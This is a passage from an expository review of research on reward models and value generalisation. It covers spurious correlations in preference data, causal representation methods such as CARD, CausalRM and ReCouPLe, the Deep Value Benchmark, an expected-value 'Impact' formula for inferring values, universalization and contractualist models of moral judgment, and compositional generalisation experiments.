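Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback to test the effect of poor overlap. Each reply in this dataset has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and marked the reply with the higher reward in each pair as preferred. The reward models were given the texts and these preferences, but not the scores.

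They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs of replies. The difference in truthfulness between the two replies and the difference in how well they followed instructions had a correlation of 0 in the first set, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the others. They then tested each model on unseen pairs of the kind it had trained on, and on pairs in which one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The correlation across this second group was −0.8.

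| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy on similar pairs falls by less than two points, so a developer who tested only on such pairs would barely notice a problem. Accuracy on the reversed pairs falls by almost seven points, which leaves it not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

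This happens because a reply that is both more truthful and better at following instructions wins whatever weight each feature has, so only pairs in which the features conflict reveal the weights. If the leads follow a normal distribution, half of all pairs conflict when the correlation is zero, but only 30% do at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what developers face.

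Even the model trained without any correlation lost about five points on the reversed pairs, so correlation doesn't explain the whole gap between the columns. The loss is probably because the two features partly offset each other on those pairs, leaving a smaller difference in reward to detect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also stress that the failure is statistical. Enough data would in principle reveal the weights unless the correlation were perfect, in which case no pairs would conflict.

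### When the rater's aim goes with the prompt

Their second experiment combines poor overlap with confounding. It uses a two-part public dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. In one part, people asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the dataset labels the less harmful reply as preferred. Nobody in the original data judged replies to dangerous requests by helpfulness alone, although Siththaranjan and colleagues had since added artificial judgments of this kind.

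Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed the original and the artificial judgments in different proportions and gave their models each rater's aim. The base model took the aim as an extra input. A second model learned one set of features from the text and passed it to two separate output heads, one for each aim. A third added an adversary, a small network trained to predict the rater's aim from the learned features, while the features were trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to stop the features from encoding what type of prompt the text came from.

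The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a dangerous request judged by helpfulness.

| Training cases in which aim and prompt matched | Base | Two heads | Two heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary helped most when there were only a few mismatched cases. When there were none, all three models fell just below 55%, and the model with the adversary did worst, though it was still the best of the three on matched cases, at 68.4%. So a better design can make more use of a few informative examples, but here it could not make up for having none.

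The experiment also gave the models the criterion each rater was judging by, which real developers rarely know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices, or inferring their criteria from other information about them. They expect better data to help more than better networks, and recommend generating pairs of replies that differ in a single feature.

### Why the features themselves are hard to find

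This assumes that the features are known. In practice nobody can list everything that affects people's approval of a text, let alone score every reply on each item, so a network has to learn the features from the data. The network can mistakenly include a spurious feature, such as length, or leave out one that matters. If it leaves one out, the reward model will attribute that feature's effect to whatever tends to occur with it.

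Causal representation learning is the study of when one can recover hidden variables from the data they generate. Its starting point is a negative result from the 1990s. Without further assumptions, the data generally do not determine the hidden variables, even if these are independent of each other, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains.

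For example, suppose that truthfulness and warmth vary independently across replies, and that each follows a bell curve of the same width. Their sum and difference are then also independent, follow bell curves, and describe each reply just as completely. Nothing in the texts alone would lead a network to learn truthfulness and warmth rather than their sum and difference. But a developer who wants to ignore warmth needs the two features separated, because the sum and the difference both include warmth.

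Further information can distinguish truthfulness and warmth from their sum and difference. Suppose a second collection of replies is warmer on average but equally truthful. The sum and the difference both change between the collections, but truthfulness doesn't. Ng and colleagues cite proofs that hidden variables can be recovered from several such distributions, or from several views of the same item. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite other proofs that rely on interventions, which are deliberate changes to chosen variables. For text, an intervention might be rewriting every reply in a warmer tone without changing its content.

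Ng and colleagues add two theorems for reward models. The first requires a surrogate, a known label for the spurious attribute, such as whether a reply contains a flattering phrase. The theorem recovers the group of features that are independent of the surrogate. It doesn't separate them from each other, but a reward model doesn't require that.

Ng and colleagues note that two values of the surrogate can be enough, but the theorem's main condition is more demanding than this suggests. The probability of every event that depends on the spurious features must change with the surrogate. Suppose that warmth averages 0 in one collection and 1 in the other, with the same spread. The distance of warmth from 0.5 then has the same distribution in both, so it would appear unrelated to the surrogate, and the condition fails.

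Requiring independence can also remove too much. If complete answers tend to be long, completeness is correlated with length, so a method that keeps only what is independent of length will discard some or all of it.

The second theorem requires several raters instead of a surrogate, and each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of some of the features. If one rater responds to truthfulness, warmth and length, and another to truthfulness, warmth and flattery, the theorem shows that truthfulness and warmth can be recovered as a group. Ng and colleagues conclude that these shared features are the ones that ought to count by assuming that every rater cares about all the genuine features and that no spurious feature influences every rater. They acknowledge that without these assumptions, a bias shared by all raters would be indistinguishable from a value. A value held by only some raters would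 be lost, like deference to elders under IRM.

### Three methods and the changes they survived

Ng and colleagues turned their first theorem into a method called CARD. An encoder compresses each text into two groups of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the text from both. A penalty makes the first group independent of the surrogate, and the reward model takes only that group as input.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which also splits its description of a text in two but doesn't require anyone to name the spurious attribute. The reward depends only on the part labelled causal. An information bottleneck term in training penalises that part for containing more information than necessary. An adversary learns to predict preferences from the other part, which is trained to make those predictions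 fail.

ReCouPLe asks for more from the rater. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, designed it for robots, with raters who compare two recorded movements and give a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each movement into a vector φ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

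φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Each part contributes to the reward, and training requires the part along the reason to account for the preference. One version, ReCouPLe-EC, also pushes the remaining part to give the two movements equal rewards. Another, ReCouPLe-IC, only requires that the reward from the remaining part differ less between the movements than the reward from the part along the reason. If a robot was always praised for lifting a large red cube, redness should then end up in the remaining part, which cannot explain the praise.

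The table compares each method with an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. The CARD figures are the lowest accuracy over a range of test conditions. The ReCouPLe figures are averages over the tasks in each test, for the better of its two versions.

| Method | What changed between training and test | Ordinary model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | A stock opening phrase no longer marked the better reply | 59.2% | 70.6% |
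| CausalRM | Five other mathematics datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| CausalRM | Four other dialogue datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| CARD | "Yes, you are right" no longer marked the correct answer | 47% | 63% |
| CARD | Mentions of colour no longer marked a positive shoe review | 31% | 60% |
| ReCouPLe | Cube colours swapped, positions given directly | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| ReCouPLe | Cube colours swapped, camera images | 70.5% | 98.5% |
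| ReCouPLe | Background colours swapped | 29.7% | 84.7% |
| ReCouPLe | A task absent from training | 54.7% | 66.3% |

The largest gains came where the experimenters had planted a misleading clue and then removed or reversed it. The gains on other datasets were two or three points, and it's hard to tell what produced them because those datasets differ from the training data in many unmeasured ways. These gains carried over to the systems trained with the reward models. On the five other mathematics datasets, a system trained with CausalRM answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 83.1% for one trained with the ordinary reward model and 88.5% for the best rival method.

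The methods may not succeed for the reasons their designers give. CausalRM's training measures only how well each part predicts preferences. An opening phrase that appears in 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones predicts preferences well, so by that measure it belongs in the part labelled causal. The bottleneck may contribute more to CausalRM's success than the split does. When Yang and colleagues planted the phrase, accuracy on dialogues like those in training fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model, 4.0 for an earlier method with the bottleneck but no split, and 1.7 for CausalRM.

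CARD's results raise a similar doubt. On the shoe reviews, Ng and colleagues also trained a reward model on both groups of numbers, including the spurious group. Its lowest accuracy was 55%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model and 60% for CARD, so discarding the spurious group added only 5 points. Discarding it made more difference to the average bias towards the misleading concept, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. The theorem behind CARD also doesn't cover the test with the flattering phrase, because the experimenters attached the phrase to correct answers more often than to wrong ones, so correctness was not independent of the surrogate.

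ReCouPLe's extra information has the clearest source, because the reason names the feature. In a version with two tasks, ReCouPLe chose correctly in 82% of colour-swapped trials of picking up a cube when every comparison had a reason, and in 78% when only a quarter did. A single-task model without reasons chose correctly in 54%. Reasons added little when four tasks were combined and the model received positions directly, perhaps because the large cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two, which already showed that colour was a poor guide.

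All of this was simulated, however. The software generated the preferences and the reasons together, so the reasons were far more reliable than people's explanations of their own choices.

### Which way language models lean

When a value and a superficial feature are perfectly correlated in a person's past choices, a system that predicts her next choice still has to favour one of them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured which one language models favour.

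They took values from established lists by the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and paired them with preferences that raters considered shallow, such as formal or informal address. Each test begins with a user's past choices between AI tools. In one case, the user always picks a legal tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects its past errors but never adapts. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the pairing is reversed, between a tool that avoids harm but never adapts and one that corrects its errors and adapts. If the model predicts the first, it is following the deeper value.

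Across nine models and about 105,000 trials, the models followed the deeper value 30% of the time, with individual models ranging from 23% to 40%. Showing 40 past choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. When Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to follow the deeper value, the average rose to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the superficial features.

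A rate of 30% is not an error rate, because the past choices fit both explanations equally well, as with the lions and huskies. Someone who always picks adaptive tools may simply like adaptive tools. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-driven choice is not always reasonable. The result with the explicit instruction is more informative, because the instruction removes the ambiguity about what the models should do, and they still mostly failed.

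The models may have had trouble working out which value lay behind the choices. When they were told which values were involved, they matched options to values accurately. Human participants who were told which value a user favoured also did well, predicting the user's choice correctly in 91% of trials. That confirms that the scenarios make sense, but it doesn't show that people could infer the value from the past choices alone.

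The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so current models may do better. The nine models also learned about the user only from examples in the prompt. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons, which might behave differently.

### New correlations and new features

The tests with planted clues used familiar features. The robots' reward models had been trained on large and small cubes, and on red and blue ones. Only the pairing of size and color was new. The proposition about unseen texts is also limited to familiar features, because latent overlap requires the features of the new reply to have already occurred together. Predictions about a combination that has never occurred need a rule for combining its known parts.

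Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, study when a classifier can label a single image that lies outside the support of its training data. They divide the hidden features into those that determine the label, which must stay within the range seen in training, and those that have left that range. If the second group alters only a small part of the image, such as the background, the classifier can in principle succeed however extreme the change is, so it could recognise a cow on the moon. If the second group alters every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the classes must look sufficiently different and the change must be moderate. Kong and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is impossible if the label depends on the features that have left the range.

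For human values, this means that a preference for truthful replies could carry over to a format nobody has rated, so long as people don't care about the format. This doesn't help when an option has a new feature that people care about. If nobody has judged a life in which people can pass on their memories, the data contain no cases with that feature to average over. A life of 1,000 years presents the same problem, since length matters and no judged life has been that long. Existing judgments could still help predict how people would value either option if the option mattered only through its effects on things they have already judged, such as health or company.

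## Inferring new values from the reasons behind old ones

De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin or watched him around scorpions, but is highly confident that the cousin does not want one in his bedroom tonight. He infers this by assuming that the cousin cares about his health and that a scorpion would endanger it.

De Font-Reaulx offers this kind of inference as a solution to the value generalization problem. He formalizes a person's values as a function V, which assigns each outcome the value she would give it if she encountered it. The problem is that her words and actions reveal V only for a limited set of outcomes. Statistics can fill some of the gaps, as when Spotify uses other people's listening to predict whether someone will like a band she has never heard. But this requires precedents, which don't exist for a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe.

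His alternative is to use the reasons behind the values we know. He quotes David Hume, who observed that a man will say he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. The man values exercise instrumentally, for what it leads to, but he values avoiding pain intrinsically.

### The Impact formula

De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome *o* is

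V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σᵢ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

Here r(*o*) is the intrinsic value of *o*, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the other outcomes that *o* makes more or less likely. Write ¬*x* for *x* not happening, and P for the person's own estimate of a probability. Then

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*)P(*x* | *o*) + V(¬*x*)P(¬*x* | *o*)] − [V(*x*)P(*x* | ¬*o*) + V(¬*x*)P(¬*x* | ¬*o*)].

The first bracket is the expected value, counting only *x*, if *o* happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. The expression simplifies to the difference *o* makes to the probability of *x*, multiplied by V(*x*) − V(¬*x*).

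His example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose she values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −20 without it, so the Impact is 15. If she also dislikes needles, so that r(Vaccinated) = −3, the vaccine is worth 12 to her. If she already knew she was immune, the Impact would be zero and the vaccine would be worth −3.

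The probabilities have to be causal. People who get vaccinated may also wash their hands more, but not because of the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces P(*x* | *o*) with the probability that *x* would follow if someone brought *o* about.

The inference also works backwards. An observer who knows Miriam's beliefs and how much she dislikes needles can infer from her getting the vaccine that avoiding the flu is worth more than 20 to her, since 15% of anything less would not outweigh the needle. The observer can then predict how she would value a nasal spray that didn't exist when she made her choice. De Font-Reaulx warns that a system that learns only from her behaviour might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and might go on vaccinating her after she had become immune.

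An observer who doesn't know Miriam's beliefs can't tell from her choice how bad she thinks the flu is. Miriam might think the vaccine cuts her risk by 15 percentage points and value the flu at −100, or think it cuts her risk by 30 points and value the flu at −50. The Impact is 15 either way, so both explain her choice equally well. But a drug that instantly cured a flu she already had would be worth 100 to her in the first case and 50 in the second. This is a small-scale version of the earlier problem of separating values from planning.

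Adding up the terms can also count an effect twice. If the flu would cost Miriam a week's pay, her −100 already includes that loss, so a separate term for pay would count it again. The sum is accurate only if no effect changes the value of another, but a week's pay, for example, matters more to someone who has just lost her savings.

### Known ends and new ones

The argument is most convincing for catastrophes. If a disaster would destroy health, families and everything else people care about, its value is negative on almost any weighting of those things, so we can infer that people would want to prevent it without knowing the exact weights.

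Options with mixed effects are harder to evaluate. Passing on memories might ease grief and preserve skills, but it might also expose secrets and burden children with their parents' fears. To judge whether it would be good overall, we need to know how large each effect would be, and nobody can yet check a model of those effects. Some effects may also lie outside the support. A life of 1,000 years could include 900 more years of company than anyone has had, and somebody would have to supply a value for that company before the formula can be applied.

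The formula also gives no way to find r(*o*) for something new. This hardly matters for scorpions, which most people object to only because of what they might do. But if someone had tried to predict how much people who had never heard music would value it, she might have guessed that it would help children sleep and soldiers march, and still have missed most of what people enjoy in it. Setting r(*o*) to zero for every new thing means assuming that nobody will value one for its own sake.

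De Font-Reaulx points out that people value burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have nothing obvious in common. He still rejects the view that human values are irreducibly complex, because reasons connect them. Reasons may connect instrumental values, but that leaves open what lies at the end of the chain, where Hume's man could give no further reason. If people valued only pleasure and the absence of pain, we could at least ask how pleasant a new thing would be, but de Font-Reaulx himself reports that this account of basic value has proved empirically implausible.

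He supports his view with neuroscience studies that explain motivation as the computation of expected value. But people's choices follow expected value only roughly. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, changing only the wording reversed the majority's choice.

### Whose beliefs to use

Since P stands for the person's own beliefs, V(*o*) can rest on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because he falsely believes that it has negligible effects on his health. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 to him. If he thinks the harm is worth −1, smoking has a value of 9. If an accurate estimate of the harm is −40, smoking has a value of −30 by his own standards. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help him smoke, and leaves the question open.

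A system should use his own beliefs to predict whether he will buy cigarettes, but accurate beliefs seem better for deciding what would be good for him. Few people would object to a system that just told him the facts. It is less clear what to do about beliefs that are central to someone's life. A pilgrim may value her journey because she believes that God wants her to make it. A system that replaced her beliefs with its own might estimate that the journey is worth very little to her, and she would have good reason to resent that.

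Most people have no settled beliefs about what an unfamiliar technology would do, so a system that extrapolates their values to novel options nearly always has to decide whose estimates to use. If it uses its own, those people may be unable to check them.

### Modelling how people judge

A more ambitious approach is to model how people reach moral judgments, and then run the model on cases that nobody has judged. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) does this for universalization, in which people decide whether an act is permissible by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Becoming a dentist passes this test, even though society would collapse if everyone did it, because most people who felt free to become dentists would still choose something else.

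In the main story, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook appears that catches many more fish. If more than seven people use it, the fish will die out. One vacationer, John, wants to use the hook and knows nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In another, they would all like to catch more but have decided not to use the hook, to protect the lake. John's act has the same consequences in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second.

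The model is a formula for the probability that a person finds the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(*n*)) + β)).

U(*n*) is everyone's total welfare if all *n* interested people perform the act, and U(0) is their total welfare if nobody does. The number τ sets how strongly the difference between the two affects judgments, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference. The formula uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry rule, applied to two imagined worlds instead of two replies. It gives the figures of 76% and 44% if β is −1.15 and universal interest adds 1.39 to the exponent, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can match any two percentages.

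If people judged John only by actual outcomes or existing rules, the other fishermen's interest would not have mattered, since his act harms nobody and breaks no rule in either version. But participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of an unspoken norm. Levine and colleagues tested this by keeping the restraint the same and varying whether the lake could run out of fish. When it couldn't, 93% found John's act acceptable, compared with 51% when it could. In another experiment, John ran a tour boat and would not suffer if the fish died out. People still judged him more harshly when the fishermen were interested, so they were not thinking only of his welfare.

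Levine and colleagues then asked 350 people whether the act was acceptable at six numbers of interested vacationers. For some participants the harm began at four to seven users, and for others at ten to thirteen. One pair of values for τ and β fitted the judgments in both groups well, and the fit improved when the researchers replaced their own idealised U(*n*) with ratings from a separate group. They fitted the model only to the 27% of participants whose answers varied with the number interested. Another 55% always found the act acceptable and 18% never did. Selecting participants this way guaranteed some variation, but it didn't guarantee that acceptance would drop where the harm began, as it did.

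The participants had presumably never judged this case before, and the first result held when the story was about mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams. But overfishing is a familiar kind of problem, and the story supplied every fact the model requires, including how many users the lake could support. The researchers excluded almost 40% of the people recruited for the first experiment because they failed questions that checked whether they had understood and accepted those facts. Nobody can state U(*n*) in advance for a truly novel option, so this model requires a forecast of consequences as much as the Impact formula does.

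### Waiting in line

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, wrote 25 short scenarios about people who want to skip a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. One customer has dropped his spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one simply wants a sandwich. They analysed answers from 301 participants, who said whether each person could go ahead without waiting. The participants also rated how skipping the queue would affect the people in it, and how much better or worse off everyone would be if people in that situation always skipped.

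Acceptance varied by degrees across the scenarios, so the participants weren't applying a simple rule such as "never cut in line" or "only people who aren't ordering may cut". Ratings of what would happen if everybody did it correlated most strongly with the judgments. The benefit to the person cutting in had no clear effect. These correlations can't show that universalizing produced the judgments, since people who disapproved of an act may have rated its consequences as worse for that reason. The order of the questions made no detectable difference, which is weak evidence against that possibility.

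People judged cutting in line differently at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom, although their ratings of what would happen if everyone cut in did not differ detectably between the three places. A model that learned from the deli judgments using only these ratings might therefore mispredict judgments at the airport. But the reasons for cutting in also differed between places, and they may explain the difference in judgments better than the location does.

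Awad and colleagues turned these findings into a dependency diagram in which a scenario's features affect people's evaluations, which then affect their judgments. The 2022 paper did not test the model on new scenarios. In a later summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that their model predicted human judgments better than standard machine learning methods, but this too concerned cutting in line. According to *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), the scenarios mainly varied how long the delay would be, how badly off the person would be if he had to wait, and whether cutting in defeated the purpose of the queue. A new scenario of this kind is mostly a new combination of the same three features.

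Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, came closer to a process that can run by itself. Their participants watched figures queue for water in a simple virtual world and judged those who left the queue. The researchers simulated every figure heading straight for the water and measured the result, rather than asking people what would happen if everyone left the queue. The simulated results, together with the actual harm and benefit, helped explain the judgments. A program like this can produce an answer for a layout that nobody has judged. But people can hardly run such a simulation in full, because each figure's best move depends on what all the others do. *How do People Universalize?* compares shortcuts they might use. A model with the wrong shortcut could match people's judgments in simple layouts but differ from them in complicated ones.

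### Models based on agreement

Universalization is one of several processes that psychologists have borrowed from contractualism, the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people could agree to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews the evidence for these processes. Another of them is virtual bargaining, in which people work out what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Levine and other colleagues asked participants whether someone may paint a neighbour's house blue without permission if a stranger offers them a large sum, such as a million dollars, to do it. Many said yes if the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour, and they were more willing to say yes if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably have agreed.

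Resource-rational contractualism extends this to all moral thinking. According to this theory, an ideal judgment is one people would reach by negotiating, but negotiation takes time and effort, so they usually rely on rules and rough calculations that give similar results. They rethink a rule when circumstances change and a new agreement would serve everyone better. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends the theory as a basis for AI systems.

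Two papers from 2026 make contractualism precise enough to compute, in different ways. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) represents virtual bargaining as an exchange of competing reasons, and follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in admitting only reasons that individuals have on their own behalf. A value such as the survival of the tiger would then count only through its importance to particular people. *Bounded Morality* (2026) scores a course of action by its effect on whoever does worst:

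minᵥ Σₜ γᵗ Uᵥ(*s*(*t*)).

Here Uᵥ(*s*(*t*)) is the welfare of person *v* in the situation at time *t*, and γ sets how much the future counts. The sum runs up to some time limit, and "min" selects the person with the lowest total.

The fishing experiments don't show whether Levine and colleagues' formula should use this minimum or total welfare. When the fish die out, every fisherman loses, so both measures fall. Like Count and Cap, the two measures give different results in other cases, for example if a new technology would slightly benefit a million people and ruin one. Total welfare could then rise while the minimum fell. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have been adding up welfare or simulating a bargain, and that their study can't distinguish the two.

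### The process in strange cases

The best reason to model how people form and revise rules is that they judge unfamiliar cases, and often agree about them, so their judgments must come from something more general than a list of past verdicts. A rule about hooks doesn't cover a newly invented net, but people can still ask what would happen if everyone felt free to use the net. If this process is more stable than the rules themselves, a model of it could stay accurate through changes that would make a model of people's current opinions wrong. The model in the fishing study has two adjustable numbers, which suggests that this approach would also need far less data.

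There is little evidence, however, that the process is stable. Le Pargneux describes a follow-up to the house-painting study in which about a third of people always relied on rules, a third always used virtual bargaining, and a third switched to bargaining when the stakes were high enough. A model fitted to stakes of a few thousand dollars would miss that switch if it assumed that everyone always reasons in the same way. A better model could include the switch, but only experiments with high stakes would reveal it, and researchers cannot reproduce the stakes of a decision about the future of humanity.

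People also have to decide whose interests count and how to compare them. Le Pargneux discusses the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thinks all humans share the basic structure of fairness judgments but culture determines how they weigh one person's interests against another's. If Binmore is right, a model could have the correct structure and still give the wrong answer for a society that weighs interests differently than the model assumes. Le Pargneux lists as open questions how much contractualist reasoning varies between cultures, and how well it captures moral judgments that have nothing to do with bargaining or dividing resources.

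The process might give no answer in some strange cases. To universalize an act, one first has to decide how to describe it. Levine and colleagues note that the rule behind John's choice could be "everybody may use the hook" or "everybody named John may use the hook". People reject the second without thinking, but nobody has explained how, and the right description may be far from obvious for an unfamiliar technology. The formula also requires a fixed number of interested people, *n*. Suppose people could copy themselves, and we asked what would happen if everyone felt free to do so. The copies might want to make copies too, so *n* would depend on the act being judged, and we would have to decide whether each copy's welfare counts in U(*n*).

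Even a perfect prediction of people's moral judgments might not be a good guide to action. Le Pargneux and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in five experiments that these judgments favour whoever has more bargaining power, for example because she has better alternatives if the two sides fail to agree. Their scenarios included questions such as which of two colleagues a shared taxi should drop off first. If only one company could offer a life of 1,000 years, an accurate model of those judgments might imply that it is acceptable for the company to ask for almost anything in return.

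Predicting that people would agree to something is also not the same as getting their agreement. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises the related difficulty for virtual bargaining that an imagined bargain gives nobody a reason to keep to it. The paper cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

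## When known parts fix the value of a new combination

Suppose an option has ten features, each with five possible levels. There are then 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible options, far more than people could judge. But if an option's value is the sum of a contribution from each feature, 41 judgments are enough. People judge a baseline option and the 40 options that differ from it in one feature (four other levels for each of ten features). The value of any other option is the baseline's value plus the change in value from each feature that differs.

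These judgments have to be cardinal, meaning numbers on a scale where a one-point difference means the same everywhere. A ranking of the 41 options would not show whether two small improvements outweigh one large one. Comparisons can supply such numbers under the Bradley-Terry rule, but each number takes many comparisons.

Errors also accumulate. The value of an option that differs from the baseline in all ten features is the sum of ten of the judgments minus nine times the baseline's value. If each judgment has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the result's error has a standard deviation of √(10 + 81), or about 9.5 points. Most of this comes from the baseline, so averaging many judgments of the baseline would reduce it to just over three points.

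### A table with one empty cell

The smallest case has two features with two levels each. Suppose people have judged three kinds of life and given them these values:

| | With company | Solitary |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | 40 | 20 |
| Long life | 70 | ? |

Under additivity, a long life is worth 30 points more than a short one, whether or not the person has company. A short solitary life is worth 20 points, so a long solitary life is worth 20 + 30 = 50 points.

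But extra years may be worth less to someone who is alone. Features interact when the contribution of one depends on the level of another. If length and company interact, the missing value is 50 + δ. All three judgments fit equally well whatever δ is, because δ affects only the empty cell. If δ is −60, the long solitary life is worth −10, and asking more people about the other three lives would not reveal this.

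Some rules allow interaction and still determine the missing value. If the contributions multiply, a long life is worth 1.75 times as much as a short one, so the long solitary life is worth 35. That makes it worse than a short life with company, which is worth 40, whereas adding the contributions would make it better.

So compositionality predicts the value of a new combination only if it restricts how the parts combine. In *What makes Models Compositional?*, Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024) start from the linguists' principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. They cite a 1994 result by Zadrozny that any assignment of meanings can be given a compositional form. The same is true of the table, since a rule that adds an arbitrary δ for long solitary lives still computes the whole from its parts.

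### Two shapes in one picture

With pictures, researchers can fill in the empty cell and check the answer. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, trained networks to draw two simple shapes, or sprites, on a black background. The input was ten numbers, which gave each sprite's horizontal and vertical position, shape, size and colour. In the training pictures, one sprite always had a standard form while the other varied freely. The test used every combination, so most test pictures showed two sprites that the networks had drawn before, but never together.

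They compared an ordinary network with a compositional one. The compositional network draws the two sprites separately, then combines the drawings using a fixed rule that the front sprite covers the back one. A score of 1 means the drawings are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than the average picture.

| Network | Training pictures | Score on similar pictures | Score on all combinations |
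|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random combinations | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Compositional | Random combinations | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Ordinary | One sprite always standard | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Compositional | One sprite always standard | 0.957 | 0.951 |

The first row shows that the ordinary network could draw all the combinations after training on a random sample of them. When it had seen each sprite vary only beside a standard partner, its drawings of new pairs were less accurate than the average picture would have been. The compositional network was almost as accurate with this restricted training as with the random sample.

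Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a network which matches the training pictures exactly will also draw every new combination correctly, under these conditions:

- The network combines the parts by the same rule as the process that made the pictures.
- Every form that each part takes in the test also occurs somewhere in training.
- The training pictures reveal enough of each part to reconstruct it. With sprites, this roughly means that every pixel of the back sprite is visible in at least one picture.
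- The functions involved are smooth enough to differentiate, and the network draws the separate parts correctly in at least one training case.

The proof is easiest to see when the picture is the sum of the two drawings. If one sprite changes while the other stays the same, the whole change in the picture comes from the sprite that changed. Following such changes through all of a sprite's forms gives its contribution up to a constant, which the last condition fixes.

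Breaking the conditions had the expected effects. When training left out a range of horizontal positions for one sprite, the overall score fell only to 0.895, but the errors were concentrated in that range. When the sprites were always so close together that part of the back one never showed, the score fell to 0.589. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a version with transparent sprites violated the third condition and still worked well.

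In human values, too, one part of an option can hide the value of another. If raters give every dangerous reply the lowest mark, however polite, a developer can't learn the value of politeness from those marks and would need judgments of safe replies, where politeness can make a difference. The theorem also requires an exact match on the training data. It gives no bound on the error when the match is only approximate, as it always is with human judgments.

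### Finding the parts

Wiedemer and colleagues told their networks which numbers described which sprite. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, gave theirs only pictures. An additive decoder turns a list of hidden variables *z* into a picture by splitting the list into groups and adding up one picture per group:

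*f*(*z*) = Σ_B *f*_B(*z*_B),

where *z*_B is the group of variables that describes object B. Suppose the real pictures also arise in this way, and the network reproduces all the training pictures exactly. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, each group of learned variables corresponds to one real object. The decoder can then draw any combination of object states that it has seen separately. One of the further conditions is that the training pictures form a single connected region, and another is that each object's picture changes in a sufficiently nonlinear way as its variables change.

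A test of this used pictures of two balls that move up and down, leaving out every picture with both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw both balls high, but a non-additive one couldn't. On a 0-to-100 scale of how well the learned variables tracked the balls' true heights in the omitted pictures, the additive decoder averaged 89.5 and the non-additive one 73.7.

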